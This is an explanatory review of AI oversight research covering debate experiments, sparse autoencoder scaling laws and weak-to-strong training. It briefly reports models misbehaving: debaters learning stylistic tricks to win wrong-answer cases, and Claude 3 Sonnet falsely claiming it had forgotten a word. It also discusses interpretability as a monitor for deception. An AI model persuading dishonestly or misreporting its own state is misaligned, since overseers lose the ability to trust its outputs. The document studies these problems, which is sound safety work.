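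A debater could easily invent a passage that the judge could not check, so the researchers added a simple program that searched the text for each quotation and marked it as verified or unverified. They told the judge to trust only verified quotations. Debaters could still quote selectively, and their opponents were supposed to expose this.

Khan and colleagues used science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s. They kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, but that fewer than half of readers given 45 seconds with the story had. For the wrong answer, they used the one readers had found most tempting. Hiding the story from the judge was useful because it put even the best available model at a disadvantage, while the researchers still knew the right answers.

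### Anthropic's first curve

Radhakrishnan's study at Anthropic used versions of Claude 2 as both debaters and judge. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's, because models in earlier attempts had failed to engage with each other. Training rewarded each debater according to how much more confident the judge was in that debater's answer than in the other one. The judge also learned from correct answers during the same training run.

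The debaters became more persuasive, gaining about 100 Elo points according to Bowman. On 500 questions kept out of training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over the run, while a judge that saw no debate stayed at about 67%. But each of the judge's figures is an average over all the debaters, so the improvement came from training the judge. Radhakrishnan plotted accuracy against debater Elo and found no strong effect for any version of the judge.

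Radhakrishnan had hoped for an upward slope, but attributed the result to the limited abilities of the models of the time and did not think it counted heavily against debate. That may be right, but almost any disappointing result from an early model could be explained the same way.

More worryingly, in the project's early experiments, when only the debater was being trained, it learned stylistic tricks that swayed the judge. It would open its case for a wrong answer by saying that the other answer might look correct at first glance, but that its own had better support on closer reading. Training the judge alongside the debater solved the problem, but the safety argument is about a judge who stays the same while the debaters improve.

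### A clear rise with twenty debaters

Three months later, Khan and colleagues published a much wider comparison. They made 20 debaters from four models (GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3), using best-of-N sampling with N up to 32. Some debaters also revised their arguments in response to a critic model. Debates lasted three rounds, and each argument could be at most 150 words. The ratings ran from about 140 down to roughly −200, a range of around 350 points. The lower figure is an estimate based on the weakest debater's match results.

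GPT-4-Turbo was the main judge. The researchers calculated debaters' skill ratings from debates on 291 questions and measured judge accuracy on 400 others, so quirks of particular questions could not explain a link between the two. Skill and accuracy were strongly correlated. Better debaters had a larger advantage when defending the correct answer, and the judge was more accurate when better debaters faced copies of themselves. Accuracy also rose with debater skill when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge.

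The study's best-known figures come from its strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo submitting the best of 16 arguments:

| Help given to the judge | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None (naive judge) | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the story. Using an adapted version of OpenAI's recovery score, Khan and colleagues found that debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between the naive judge and the judge who had read the story.

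The 88% for human judges is a single data point, from 21 people judging 47 questions with one strong debater. In a smaller experiment, people also judged two weaker debaters, rated 79 and −60, and were clearly less accurate than with the strong one. But the two weaker debaters produced very similar results, although the gap between their ratings was more than twice the gap between the better of them and GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers inferred that people and language models find different things persuasive. This weakens the curve as evidence about human supervision, since its horizontal axis measures how persuasive debaters are to models.

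With consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. This is partly arithmetic, because consultants defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes them is right 50% of the time, and a judge who believes them 90% of the time is right at most 60% of the time. In his talk, Michael said the model judge believed consultants around 90% of the time and called it far too exploitable. Researchers later disputed how much the comparison with consultancy shows.

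The rise in the debate curve also depended on which model selected the arguments. In the main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo both selected the best-of-N arguments and judged the debates. When a different model selected the arguments, the link between skill and accuracy was weaker. Models also tended to concede when defending a wrong answer, which makes a judge look better than it is. The researchers rewrote their prompts to reduce this. They warned that their results might not hold for deceptive models, because the debaters had all been trained in ways that encourage honesty.

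Quotations strongly affected the judge's accuracy. The judge was less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote than when they could do both, and more accurate when they could only quote. Stronger debaters also tended to use more verified quotations, so the Elo ratings probably partly measured skill at finding the right passage.

### Nine tasks and a weaker rise

In July 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind used nine tasks to test whether the result would hold beyond hidden stories, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Three tasks involved a text that only the debaters could see: questions about Wikipedia articles, difficult science questions with an expert's explanation as the hidden text, and QuALITY. In five others, including mathematics, logic and the same science questions without the explanation, the judge had the same information as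 the debaters. The ninth used images, which the judge could also see.

Their curve had only five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and a version of Gemini Pro 1.5 that submitted the best of four arguments. The main judge was Gemini Pro 1.5, and each debater made just one argument. The researchers divided rating gaps by 500 instead of 400 in the Elo formula, so a 100-point gap means a 61% chance of winning on their scale, compared with 64% on Khan's.

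On the tasks with hidden text, stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, though the effect was smaller and less consistent than in Khan's study. On the tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, both the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy varied less, and there was little sign that accuracy rose with debater skill. Results were broadly similar with the weaker Gemini Pro 1.0 as judge. Choosing the best of four arguments raised a debater's rating but did not significantly raise the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues called this a mildly negative sign, since best-of-N sampling is meant to imitate the effect of training.

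With five debaters, one misplaced point can change the apparent trend. GPT-3.5 had lower ratings than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because Gemini judges prefer arguments written by Gemini models.

The study also compared debate with letting the judge answer directly, a harder baseline to beat than consultancy. Debate did better on the hidden-text tasks, except with the weakest judge, but every judge did better still when it could read the text. On the text-only tasks without hidden information, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate.

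Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but Kenton and colleagues thought consultancy was probably a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong half the time. They also tested a more realistic version, in which the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges were about equally likely to believe a consultant that had chosen the right answer and one that had chosen the wrong answer. In a debate, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice, though somewhat more likely to reject a right one.

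### Why the three curves differ

None of the three studies gives its slope as a number in the text, so a comparison has to be rough.

| Study | Debaters | Range of skill | Judge | Accuracy as skill rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radhakrishnan | Claude 2 at several stages of training, with various values of N | About 100 points gained through optimisation | Claude 2 at three stages of training | No strong effect |
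| Khan and colleagues | 20, from four models | About 350 points | GPT-4-Turbo, then two weaker models | Clear rise |
| Kenton and colleagues | 5, from four models | Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5, on a different scale | Gemini Pro 1.5, then Gemini Pro 1.0 | Modest rise with hidden text, little without |

The range of debater skill probably explains some of the difference. If Khan's weakest debaters left judge accuracy at the naive 48% and the strongest raised it to 76%, accuracy rose 28 percentage points over about 350 Elo points, or 8 percentage points per 100 Elo. The true slope may well have been half that, which would mean a rise of 4 percentage points over Radhakrishnan's range. Accuracy measured on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a rise of that size would have been easy to miss.

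Another likely reason is how much the judge depended on the debaters. Khan's naive judge did no better than chance, whereas Radhakrishnan's judge scored about 67% without any debate, so it had less to learn from a good debater. Kenton and colleagues similarly explained the difference between their own tasks by the judge's need to rely on the debaters when the text is hidden.

Debate length seems to matter less. Radhakrishnan's debaters never answered each other and Khan's had three rounds, but both later studies found that extra rounds did not make model judges more accurate. This fits poorly with the theory behind debate, in which rebuttals should expose lies.

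### A gap in information and a gap in ability

If a judge lacks information because they have not read a story, showing them the right paragraph may settle the question, and a program can confirm that the paragraph is real. A judge who lacks the ability to follow a proof may have all the facts and still have to work out which debater is reasoning correctly, which a quotation tool cannot check.

Kenton and colleagues saw this happen in their logic task. They read 12 debates in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer, and in 11 of them the cause was a logical error by the judge. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use it. A better debater might have explained the flaw more clearly, but the judge would still have had to recognise that the explanation was right.

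Khan and colleagues had found the same limit before they published their rising curve. In experiments without hidden text, GPT-4 debaters argued before a GPT-4 judge on ten sets of questions, and debate beat simpler methods on only one. They also tried GPT-4 debaters with the weaker Claude 2 as judge, which is closer to the situation debate is meant for, and saw no improvement. They suspected that Claude 2 was not good enough at weighing arguments, and recommended hidden-text tasks as the best way to study debate with the models then available.

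That was a sensible way to get experiments working, but it limits what the curve can show. People supervising a superhuman system may lack information it has, and debate could help them if the evidence is easy to check. They will probably also be worse at reasoning than the system, and the curves offer little support for debate in that case. Kenton's tasks without hidden text are an imperfect test of that case because the main judge was at least as capable as every debater. The similar results with Gemini Pro 1.0 as the judge are more informative, but they come from one weaker judge and five debaters.

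### The case for more work on debate

All three groups, including the one that found no clear trend, used their results to argue for more research. Radhakrishnan concluded that debate showed promise "in a simple and constrained setting", and that this was probably enough for Anthropic to continue its plans. The next steps would include more tasks, human judges, and tests with models scheming against their supervisors.

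Bowman, who worked on the same programme, presented the findings at a workshop in December 2023. He reported that the judge's accuracy had risen from 73% to 78% and that the debaters had gained 100 Elo points, and concluded that the system was getting better at finding the truth even as the dishonest debater became more effective. Both gains were real, but Radhakrishnan's curve gives little reason to think that the debaters' gain caused the judge's.

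Khan and colleagues described their curve as "weak evidence" that debate produces truthful information when both sides play as well as possible, and said it suggested that training models to win debates might make them more truthful. Michael went further in his October 2024 talk. He took the curve as a sign that developers would be "in good shape" if they kept training the stronger AI to win, and mentioned that an NYU team had since trained its own debaters and also seen a rise. He acknowledged that DeepMind's results on other tasks were disappointing, but he thought that models were still poor at judging and debating, and that debate would need as much investment as reinforcement learning from human feedback to become competitive.

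At least one grant came before the curve was published. Khan received $55,000 for computing costs in October 2023, four months before the paper, according to the funder's page, *Akbir Khan*. The funder described him as one of the first people to get positive results from debate between language models.

Government researchers also took up debate. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) chose to focus first on using AI-assisted oversight to train honest systems, drawing on theory and evidence from training. The institute's paper *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how debate might support an argument that an AI system is safe, and what research that would still require. Irving, who had proposed debate in 2018, was a co-author. It is hard to know how much the curves influenced this work, since the theory was already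 a reason to pursue it. Of the three curves, only Radhakrishnan's came from debaters trained to win, and it showed no clear rise.

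## April to June 2024: scaling laws for sparse autoencoders

Weak-to-strong training and debate both depend on a model's outputs, so either might fail to detect a model that had learned to deceive its supervisors. Interpretability researchers hope to check what happens inside the model as well. One of their main tools in 2024 was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) as a combination of a few active units from a very large set. Researchers call these units latents and hope each one corresponds to a single concept, such as sarcasm or a bug in code.

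In spring 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI found that the error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) falls smoothly as the SAE gets bigger. These curves were tidier than the ones for weak-to-strong training and debate, and OpenAI fitted a formula to its own. But the error measures only how well the SAE copies the activations, and a good copy does little for safety unless people can understand the features that make it up.

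### How a sparse autoencoder works

Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The paper suggests that models may store more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction, or pattern across many neurons. If only a few concepts are active at a time, a second network might be able to separate them.

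Take GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that represents each token, at a given layer, as a list of 768 numbers. An SAE's encoder turns this list, x, into a much longer list, z, with one entry for each latent. There might be 131,072 latents, nearly all of them at zero for any given token. The decoder then rebuilds the 768 numbers by adding up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its entry in z:

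z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The SAE learns the W and b terms in training, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to each latent's activation. If λ is 5 and a latent's activation is 0.1, using that latent adds 0.5 to the penalty, so it reduces the total loss only if it cuts the squared error by more than 0.5. Training doesn't specify which concepts the latents should represent, so people or another language model have to work out afterwards what each latent responds to by reading the text that activates it.

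Because the penalty falls whenever any activation shrinks, training also pushes down the activations that the reconstruction needs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) avoided this with TopK, an older rule that keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. TopK needs no penalty, and it lets researchers compare SAEs of different sizes with exactly the same number of active latents.

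Some latents stop activating during training. Researchers usually call a latent dead if it has not activated in the last 10 million tokens. Dead latents use compute but contribute nothing, and they tend to stay dead because they receive no training signal.

### Doubts about reaching large models

Bricken and colleagues had tested SAEs on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with up to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations, and found the latents much easier to interpret than the neurons. But the models behind chatbots are far larger. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) recalled in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that a major concern at the time was that SAEs might not be feasible for the most advanced models and so might never contribute to AI safety in practice.

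Part of the doubt was scientific. In a one-layer model, the latents affect the output almost directly. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that this could make their results less likely to hold in deeper models, although other groups had found interpretable latents in a few. Anthropic was fairly confident on this point, and its announcement of the results, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, described the next main obstacle as engineering rather than science.

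Large SAEs were hard to train. The January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, reported that a larger share of latents died as SAEs grew. In very large SAEs, more than half could easily be dead, even when the researchers periodically reset dead ones. By then the team had also trained SAEs on models with billions of parameters and found latents that responded to the same concept in many languages.

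Researchers also lacked a good way to tell whether an SAE was working. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a single score to optimise. They tried a measure of total information, but it generally didn't match how interpretable the latents looked, so they relied on several signs, including reading examples by hand.

### Anthropic's use of scaling laws on Claude 3 Sonnet

By April 2024, Anthropic's team had settled on the training loss, which is reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty, as a useful proxy for SAE quality. In the April issue of *Circuits Updates* (2024), five of the researchers explained that this let them treat SAEs like any other machine learning problem and apply the methods of Kaplan and Hoffmann. The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. The researchers varied both numbers on a small four-layer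 model and looked for the combination with the lowest loss at each compute budget.

The same team wrote in a note on how it trained SAEs that the work had focused on lowering the loss and "didn't grapple with loss not being the ultimate objective". The note on scaling laws included a similar warning that the link between loss and usefulness was imperfect and might break down at sufficient scale.

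In May, Templeton and colleagues applied the approach to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model that Anthropic then offered to customers. They trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of the model. As compute increased, the loss fell approximately as a power law, and the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. They used the fitted trends to decide how long to train the largest SAE and to choose learning rates for the larger runs.

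| Latents | Share dead | Latents alive (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

This is a sensible use of a scaling law, much like what Hoffmann's group did with Chinchilla. A developer who has already decided to train a large SAE only needs the line to fit the data and hold a little beyond it.

Other measures can depart from their earlier trends while the loss falls as predicted, as happened with dead latents. In April, the team reported that its new training method left fewer than 1% of latents dead and that it had scaled to several million latents without problems. But 35% of the latents in the 4-million-latent SAE on Sonnet were dead. The 34-million-latent SAE was nominally eight times larger but had only about 4.3 times as many living latents.

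Templeton and colleagues called the loss "only a proxy" for interpretable latents that explain the model's behaviour, and said it was unclear how to trade reconstruction against sparsity. A different sparsity penalty, based on the tanh function, had improved their proxy scores but made the latents less interpretable, and they didn't know why.

### What the larger dictionaries revealed

In the smallest dictionary (the full set of latents) for Sonnet, one latent responded to San Francisco. The 4-million-latent dictionary had two latents in its place, and the 34-million-latent dictionary had eleven more specific ones. The two larger dictionaries also had latents for earthquakes, which had no close counterpart near the San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary. So larger dictionaries split old concepts into finer ones and added new ones.

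To measure coverage, Templeton and colleagues searched for latents matching 100 to 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They found that if a dictionary has N living latents, a concept has roughly an even chance of getting its own latent when it appears about once in every N tokens of text. For the largest dictionary, that means about once in 12 million tokens. For the same chance, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion living latents, more than 80 times as many as the largest one had.

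This relationship may be more useful than the loss curve for judging safety value, because it gives some idea of what an SAE will miss. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. Several general latents can together pick out something specific, so a missing latent doesn't mean the information is missing. Still, someone looking for signs of a rare and dangerous plan would probably want a dedicated latent for it, and rare concepts get latents last.

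Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the concepts in Sonnet. They estimated that finding them all in every layer with existing methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet had, and concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" gave better evidence that the latents were meaningful. A language model explained 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, then used the explanations to predict their activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly more accurate for the latents on average. Changing a latent's value also changed Sonnet's behaviour in ways that matched the latent's apparent meaning. For example, when the researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its usual maximum, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

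Other latents responded to deception, power-seeking, flattery, biological weapons and security flaws in code. The researchers warned against drawing strong conclusions from these latents, since a model can represent lies without telling any. In one experiment they asked Sonnet to forget a word, which it can't do, and it said it had. A latent for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When the researchers increased that latent's activation, Sonnet replied that it still knew the word.

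The demonstration is encouraging, but it is far from a reliable lie detector. For some latents, the researchers could show that strong activations nearly always meant the concept was present. They had more trouble measuring how often a latent failed to activate when its concept was present, and those misses matter a great deal for monitoring.

Templeton and colleagues also made a small comparison with a simpler method. Using the same few examples that had helped them find certain latents, they subtracted Sonnet's average activation on the negative examples from its average on the positive ones. The resulting directions were impossible to interpret and mostly failed to steer the model. They concluded only that SAEs might have an advantage when examples are scarce. Researchers with plenty of labelled examples would not normally need such a crude probe.

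### OpenAI's joint law

OpenAI published its study in June 2024, the month after it disbanded the Superalignment team, whose interpretability group had done the work. Leo Gao, the first author, had also led the 2022 study of reward model overoptimization.

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and on models from the GPT-4 family, including GPT-4 itself. To reduce the number of dead latents, they started the encoder and decoder with matching directions and added a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct what the other latents had missed. Without any such measures, up to 90% of latents died in their tests. In their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, only 7% were dead.

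They measured error as a fraction of the error from always predicting the average activation. A score of 1 means the SAE has learned nothing useful, and 0 means a perfect copy. For SAEs trained on GPT-4 until they stopped improving, the error followed a joint law in the number of latents, n, and the number active per token, k:

L(n, k) = exp(α + βₖ ln k + βₙ ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

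The fitted constants were α = −0.50, βₖ = 0.26, βₙ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The logarithms are natural.

The formula is less complicated than it looks. With k = 32, ln k is about 3.466. The first exponent becomes 0.401 − 0.163 ln n and the second becomes −1.615, so

L(n, 32) ≈ 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.199

This is a power law with a floor, the same form that Hoffmann's group used for language models. For 2^17 latents, ln n is 11.78 and the formula gives 0.220 + 0.199, or about 0.42. For 2^24 latents, ln n is 16.64 and the formula gives 0.100 + 0.199, or about 0.30.

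| Latents | Part that shrinks with size | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^17 (131,072) | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.419 |
| 2^24 (16.8 million) | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 |
| 2^31 (2.1 billion) | 0.045 | 0.199 | 0.244 |

Making the SAE 128 times larger cuts the total error by 29%. A second 128-fold increase would cut it by only another 18%. The figure for 16.8 million latents is also a projection, because Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to train their largest SAE until it stopped improving.

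Training compute also grows faster than SAE size. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for full training rose roughly as n^0.65, so an SAE 128 times larger would need about 23 times as many tokens. If compute is proportional to latents multiplied by tokens, the first 29% cut requires about 3,000 times the compute. Gao and colleagues noted that the number of tokens must eventually grow even faster, because each latent would otherwise have less and less text to learn from.

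Reconstruction improves when more latents can be active. At k = 128, the exponent rises from 0.163 to 0.221 and the floor drops to about 0.18. But the law holds only while k is small compared with the length of the activation list. As k approaches that length, reconstruction becomes trivial and the latents no longer need to be sparse.

### What the floor might mean

Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor on the error, because a large enough autoencoder could in principle reach zero error, unlike a language model predicting text. They added the floor because the law fitted much better with it.

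They suspect that activations are a mixture of parts with more and less structure, and that the error on the less structured parts falls more slowly as the SAE grows. In the extreme case, some of the activation is pure noise, so they trained SAEs on lists of 768 random numbers. The error fell with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small. Doubling the number of latents therefore cut the error by about 3% on noise, compared with 16% for the part of GPT-2's error above the floor. On a plot covering a limited range, error that falls so slowly would look much like a constant.

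If the floor is mostly noise, it may not matter for safety. But the researchers also considered that activations might contain other kinds of structure, and an SAE, which looks for sparse sums of directions, could miss something important there. The fit doesn't show which explanation is right, and researchers were still proposing new ones in 2026. The value of 0.199 may also be unreliable, since Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that the floor was the least stable part of the laws they fitted to language models.

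### Why a lower error can mislead

Reconstruction is easier for an SAE with more latents, even if k stays the same. Choosing 32 latents from 131,072 takes about 426 bits, while choosing 32 from 16.8 million takes about 650. The choice of latents alone can therefore carry about 50% more information through the larger SAE's bottleneck. For this reason, Gao and colleagues said that comparing errors across sizes is unfair. They also plotted the lowest error for each compute budget, as Anthropic had, but called that approach "arguably unprincipled", because people use a language model for its predictions but an SAE for its latents.

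More fundamentally, the balance between reconstruction and sparsity "degenerates in the limit". An SAE with infinitely many latents, only one of them active at a time, could have a separate latent for every possible activation. It would score perfectly on both error and sparsity but reveal nothing about how the model combines concepts, like a dictionary with a separate entry for every sentence anyone could write. A scaling curve can therefore keep improving as SAEs approach this useless solution. There is no sign that the SAEs of 2024 were close to it, but the error alone would not have shown it if they were.

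Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs on language models of increasing size, with k fixed at 32. Larger models needed larger SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error, and the error fell more slowly with SAE size than it did for smaller models. For both reasons, a developer would have to spend more on SAEs with each new generation of models to keep the same quality of reconstruction.

### Four other measures of quality

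Gao and colleagues tested their SAEs in four other ways because reconstruction was not the real goal. All four measures generally improved as the number of latents grew. This is better evidence than the error curve, but much of it comes from GPT-2 small, and each measure has problems.

**Downstream loss.** The researchers replaced a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. This tracked reconstruction error closely as SAEs grew, with k held fixed. The older way to report such results was a fidelity score:

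fidelity = (loss with activations set to zero − loss with the SAE) / (loss with activations set to zero − normal loss)

The 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2% on GPT-4, but even a poor reconstruction gets a high score because the baseline, setting the activations to zero, ruins the model. For example, if the normal loss were 2 and zeroing the activations raised it to 12, an SAE that raised the loss to 2.18 would score 98.2%, even though an increase of 0.18 is a large loss of quality for a language model. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much pretraining compute a model would need to reach the loss that GPT-4 had with the SAE in place, and found that it was 10% of what GPT-4 had used. By that measure, the reconstruction lost the benefit of the last tenfold increase in compute, so the SAE could have missed whatever GPT-4 gained from that increase.

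"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" also measured probe loss by finding the single latent that best predicted the answer to each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language. Larger SAEs had better matches. On GPT-4, the best latents also beat the best individual activations, and the scores improved during training even though the SAE never saw the labels. The measure was noisy and depended on the assumption that the chosen concepts were natural ones for the model. The comparison also left out a stronger baseline, a linear probe trained on all the activations at once, which other researchers tried in 2025.

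**Explainability.** Earlier scoring methods mostly checked that an explanation covered a latent's activations, which could make the latent look simpler than it was. For example, the explanation "the word stop" might score well for a latent that responds to "stop" only in phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop". Gao and colleagues used a program that describes each latent as a set of short word patterns, then measured both how many activations the patterns caught and how often they predicted activations that didn't occur. Larger SAEs with fewer active latents were the easiest to explain. The program could handle only very simple patterns, so the results are little evidence about abstract concepts such as deception.

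**Ablation sparsity.** If a latent stands for one concept, removing it should change the probability of only a few of the model's possible next words. "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" tested this in GPT-2 small by removing one latent at a time. Removing a latent affected the equivalent of 10 to 14% of possible next words, compared with about 60% for removing a single activation.

Raising k, the number of latents active at once, improved the probe and ablation results up to a point but made the latents harder to describe with word patterns. With k at 512, close to the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's activations, many latents were active much of the time and the trends no longer held. Choosing the best k therefore depends on which measure matters most, and none of the four measures tested a practical safety task. The researchers also warned that many of the latents' activations, especially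 in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single clear concept.

### The growth of SAE research in 2024

Much of the investment began before the two large studies appeared. Templeton and colleagues wrote that scaling SAEs had been a major priority for Anthropic's interpretability team since its one-layer results in October 2023. In April 2024, Anthropic counted 17 people on the team, out of perhaps 50 working full-time on this kind of interpretability worldwide. The team had hired ten people in 2023 and expected to keep growing substantially into 2025.

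Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported in spring 2024 that its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic research on them. In its early results, latents sometimes gave the team better ways to steer a model, but at other times the team struggled to get any improvement.

So the curves probably did not start the expansion, but they helped answer the main objection to it. After June, it was hard to argue that SAEs worked only on toy models, or that most latents in a very large SAE would inevitably stop activating. Templeton and colleagues gave two further reasons to prefer SAEs to methods that look for one concept at a time. Developers train an SAE once and get millions of latents, and some may reveal things nobody thought to look for, as the latent for internal conflict did.

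OpenAI released its code, a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small and a website for browsing the latents of the 16-million SAE. Google DeepMind followed at the end of July with Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of two of its Gemma 2 models and selected layers of a third. The high cost of training a full set had limited research outside industry, and DeepMind's researchers hoped the release would make it easier to do more ambitious work on safety and interpretability.

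Practical uses were still largely a hope. Gao and colleagues listed steering a model's behaviour and detecting anomalies among the possible applications. They said researchers needed to study these directly and find out which metrics best predicted success.

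## 2024 to early 2026: replications and stress tests of weak-to-strong training

OpenAI ran its main weak-to-strong experiments on private models, so other researchers had to repeat them on open ones, where they soon found the same basic effect. Explaining the effect took longer, and the explanations lead to mixed predictions about how the recovery score (PGR) will change as models grow. By early 2026, researchers had also found conditions under which weak-to-strong training, or methods closely related to it, stopped working.

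### A replication with open models

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B, which has 16 times as many parameters. It tested the pair on 25 datasets, including the 22 that OpenAI had used. Every model scored almost perfectly on four of the datasets, so there was no gap to recover. PGR was positive on the other 21.

This is good evidence that the effect is real and doesn't depend on anything peculiar to GPT-4. The researchers decided when to stop training by checking the student against held-out weak labels, so they didn't need correct labels for that step. But a single pair of models gives only one point on a scaling curve, so it can't show the slope.

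The group then tried to improve on ordinary training, mostly without success. It had the trained student relabel its training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and did this twice. It tried three changes to the training objective. It also fitted simple classifiers to Llama's internal activations and used them to make predictions, replace the weak labels, or discard the 10% of examples where the classifier and the label disagreed most. The classifiers occasionally beat the student but did badly on many datasets.

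Only OpenAI's confidence loss, which pushes the student model towards its own predictions, showed any promise. It beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but a t-test on the size of the differences gave p = .135, which is weak evidence of an average gain. If both methods were equally likely to win on each dataset, 16 or more wins would occur only about 1% of the time, so the drops in performance were probably large compared with the gains. EleutherAI noted that OpenAI's plots show little benefit from the confidence loss for models of about this size. The replication therefore doesn't test OpenAI's best-known result, the recovery of nearly 80% of the performance gap between its smallest and largest models.

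EleutherAI suggested that plain training may already bring out nearly all of the strong model's knowledge of these tasks. Most of the failed methods gave more weight to the strong model's existing knowledge, so if plain training had left much of it unused, one of them might have brought it out. The suggestion is reasonable, but the methods may have been poor.

### Why a student can beat its supervisor

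The most influential mathematical explanation came from Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They studied regression, where a model predicts a number and its error is the average squared distance from the truth. They called the student's remaining disagreement with its supervisor the misfit, and proved that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

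so the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree after training.

The proof uses a version of Pythagoras' theorem. Everything the student could learn can be pictured as a flat surface, with the truth on it and the supervisor above it. Training moves the student to the point on the surface closest to the supervisor, directly below it. If the supervisor is 3 units above that point and the point is 4 units from the truth, the supervisor is 5 units from the truth. In squared distances, the supervisor's error is 25 and the student's is 16. The difference of 9 is the misfit, which is the part of the supervisor's error that the student could not represent.

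The proof assumes that the student can learn the true function and that the functions it can learn form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. The second condition holds when developers train only a model's last linear layer. If the true function is slightly outside this set, or the student trains on limited data, the inequality has additional error terms.

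In experiments on artificial data and on predicting properties of molecules, the gain was close to the misfit. Charikar and colleagues also used the formula to choose among eight students, each trained by a different supervisor on the molecular dataset Lipop. They picked the student with the lowest value of supervisor's error minus misfit, and it was the most accurate of the eight. But its error was 1.07, above the simple formula's limit of 0.90, so the extra error terms were not negligible.

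Misfit is attractive because, unlike PGR, it doesn't require correct labels, so someone supervising a superhuman model could calculate it. But it equals an improvement only if the student is the better model. When Charikar and colleagues had a poor model learn from a good one, misfit matched the accuracy lost. The same happened when they pretrained both models on very little data, because the larger model then learned a worse representation than the smaller one. A superhuman model that disagrees with its human supervisors might be correcting their mistakes or ignoring their wishes, and misfit would look the same in either case.

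Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, brought the theory closer to language models by extending it to classification with cross-entropy, the error score used in most weak-to-strong experiments. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, showed that in their classification setting, the student's gain over its supervisor can't exceed a constant times the square root of the disagreement between the two. Training the student on the supervisor's labels reduces that disagreement, and so lowers this limit on the gain.

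Long training can hurt weak-to-strong generalization. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) derives a pattern in which performance improves early and then plateaus at a level that depends on the noise in the supervisor's labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which adding more supervisor-labelled examples eventually eliminated weak-to-strong generalization, even when the student was far more capable than the supervisor.

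*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses elicitation in small two-layer networks. It assumes that pretraining has narrowed each task to a region with s dimensions, and that the weak labels only have to pick out the right direction within it. The number of examples needed then grows roughly as s^(3/2), however many dimensions the full input has. With s at 100, that is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. If pretraining hasn't found the right region for a concept, the proof doesn't guarantee that weak labels will elicit it.

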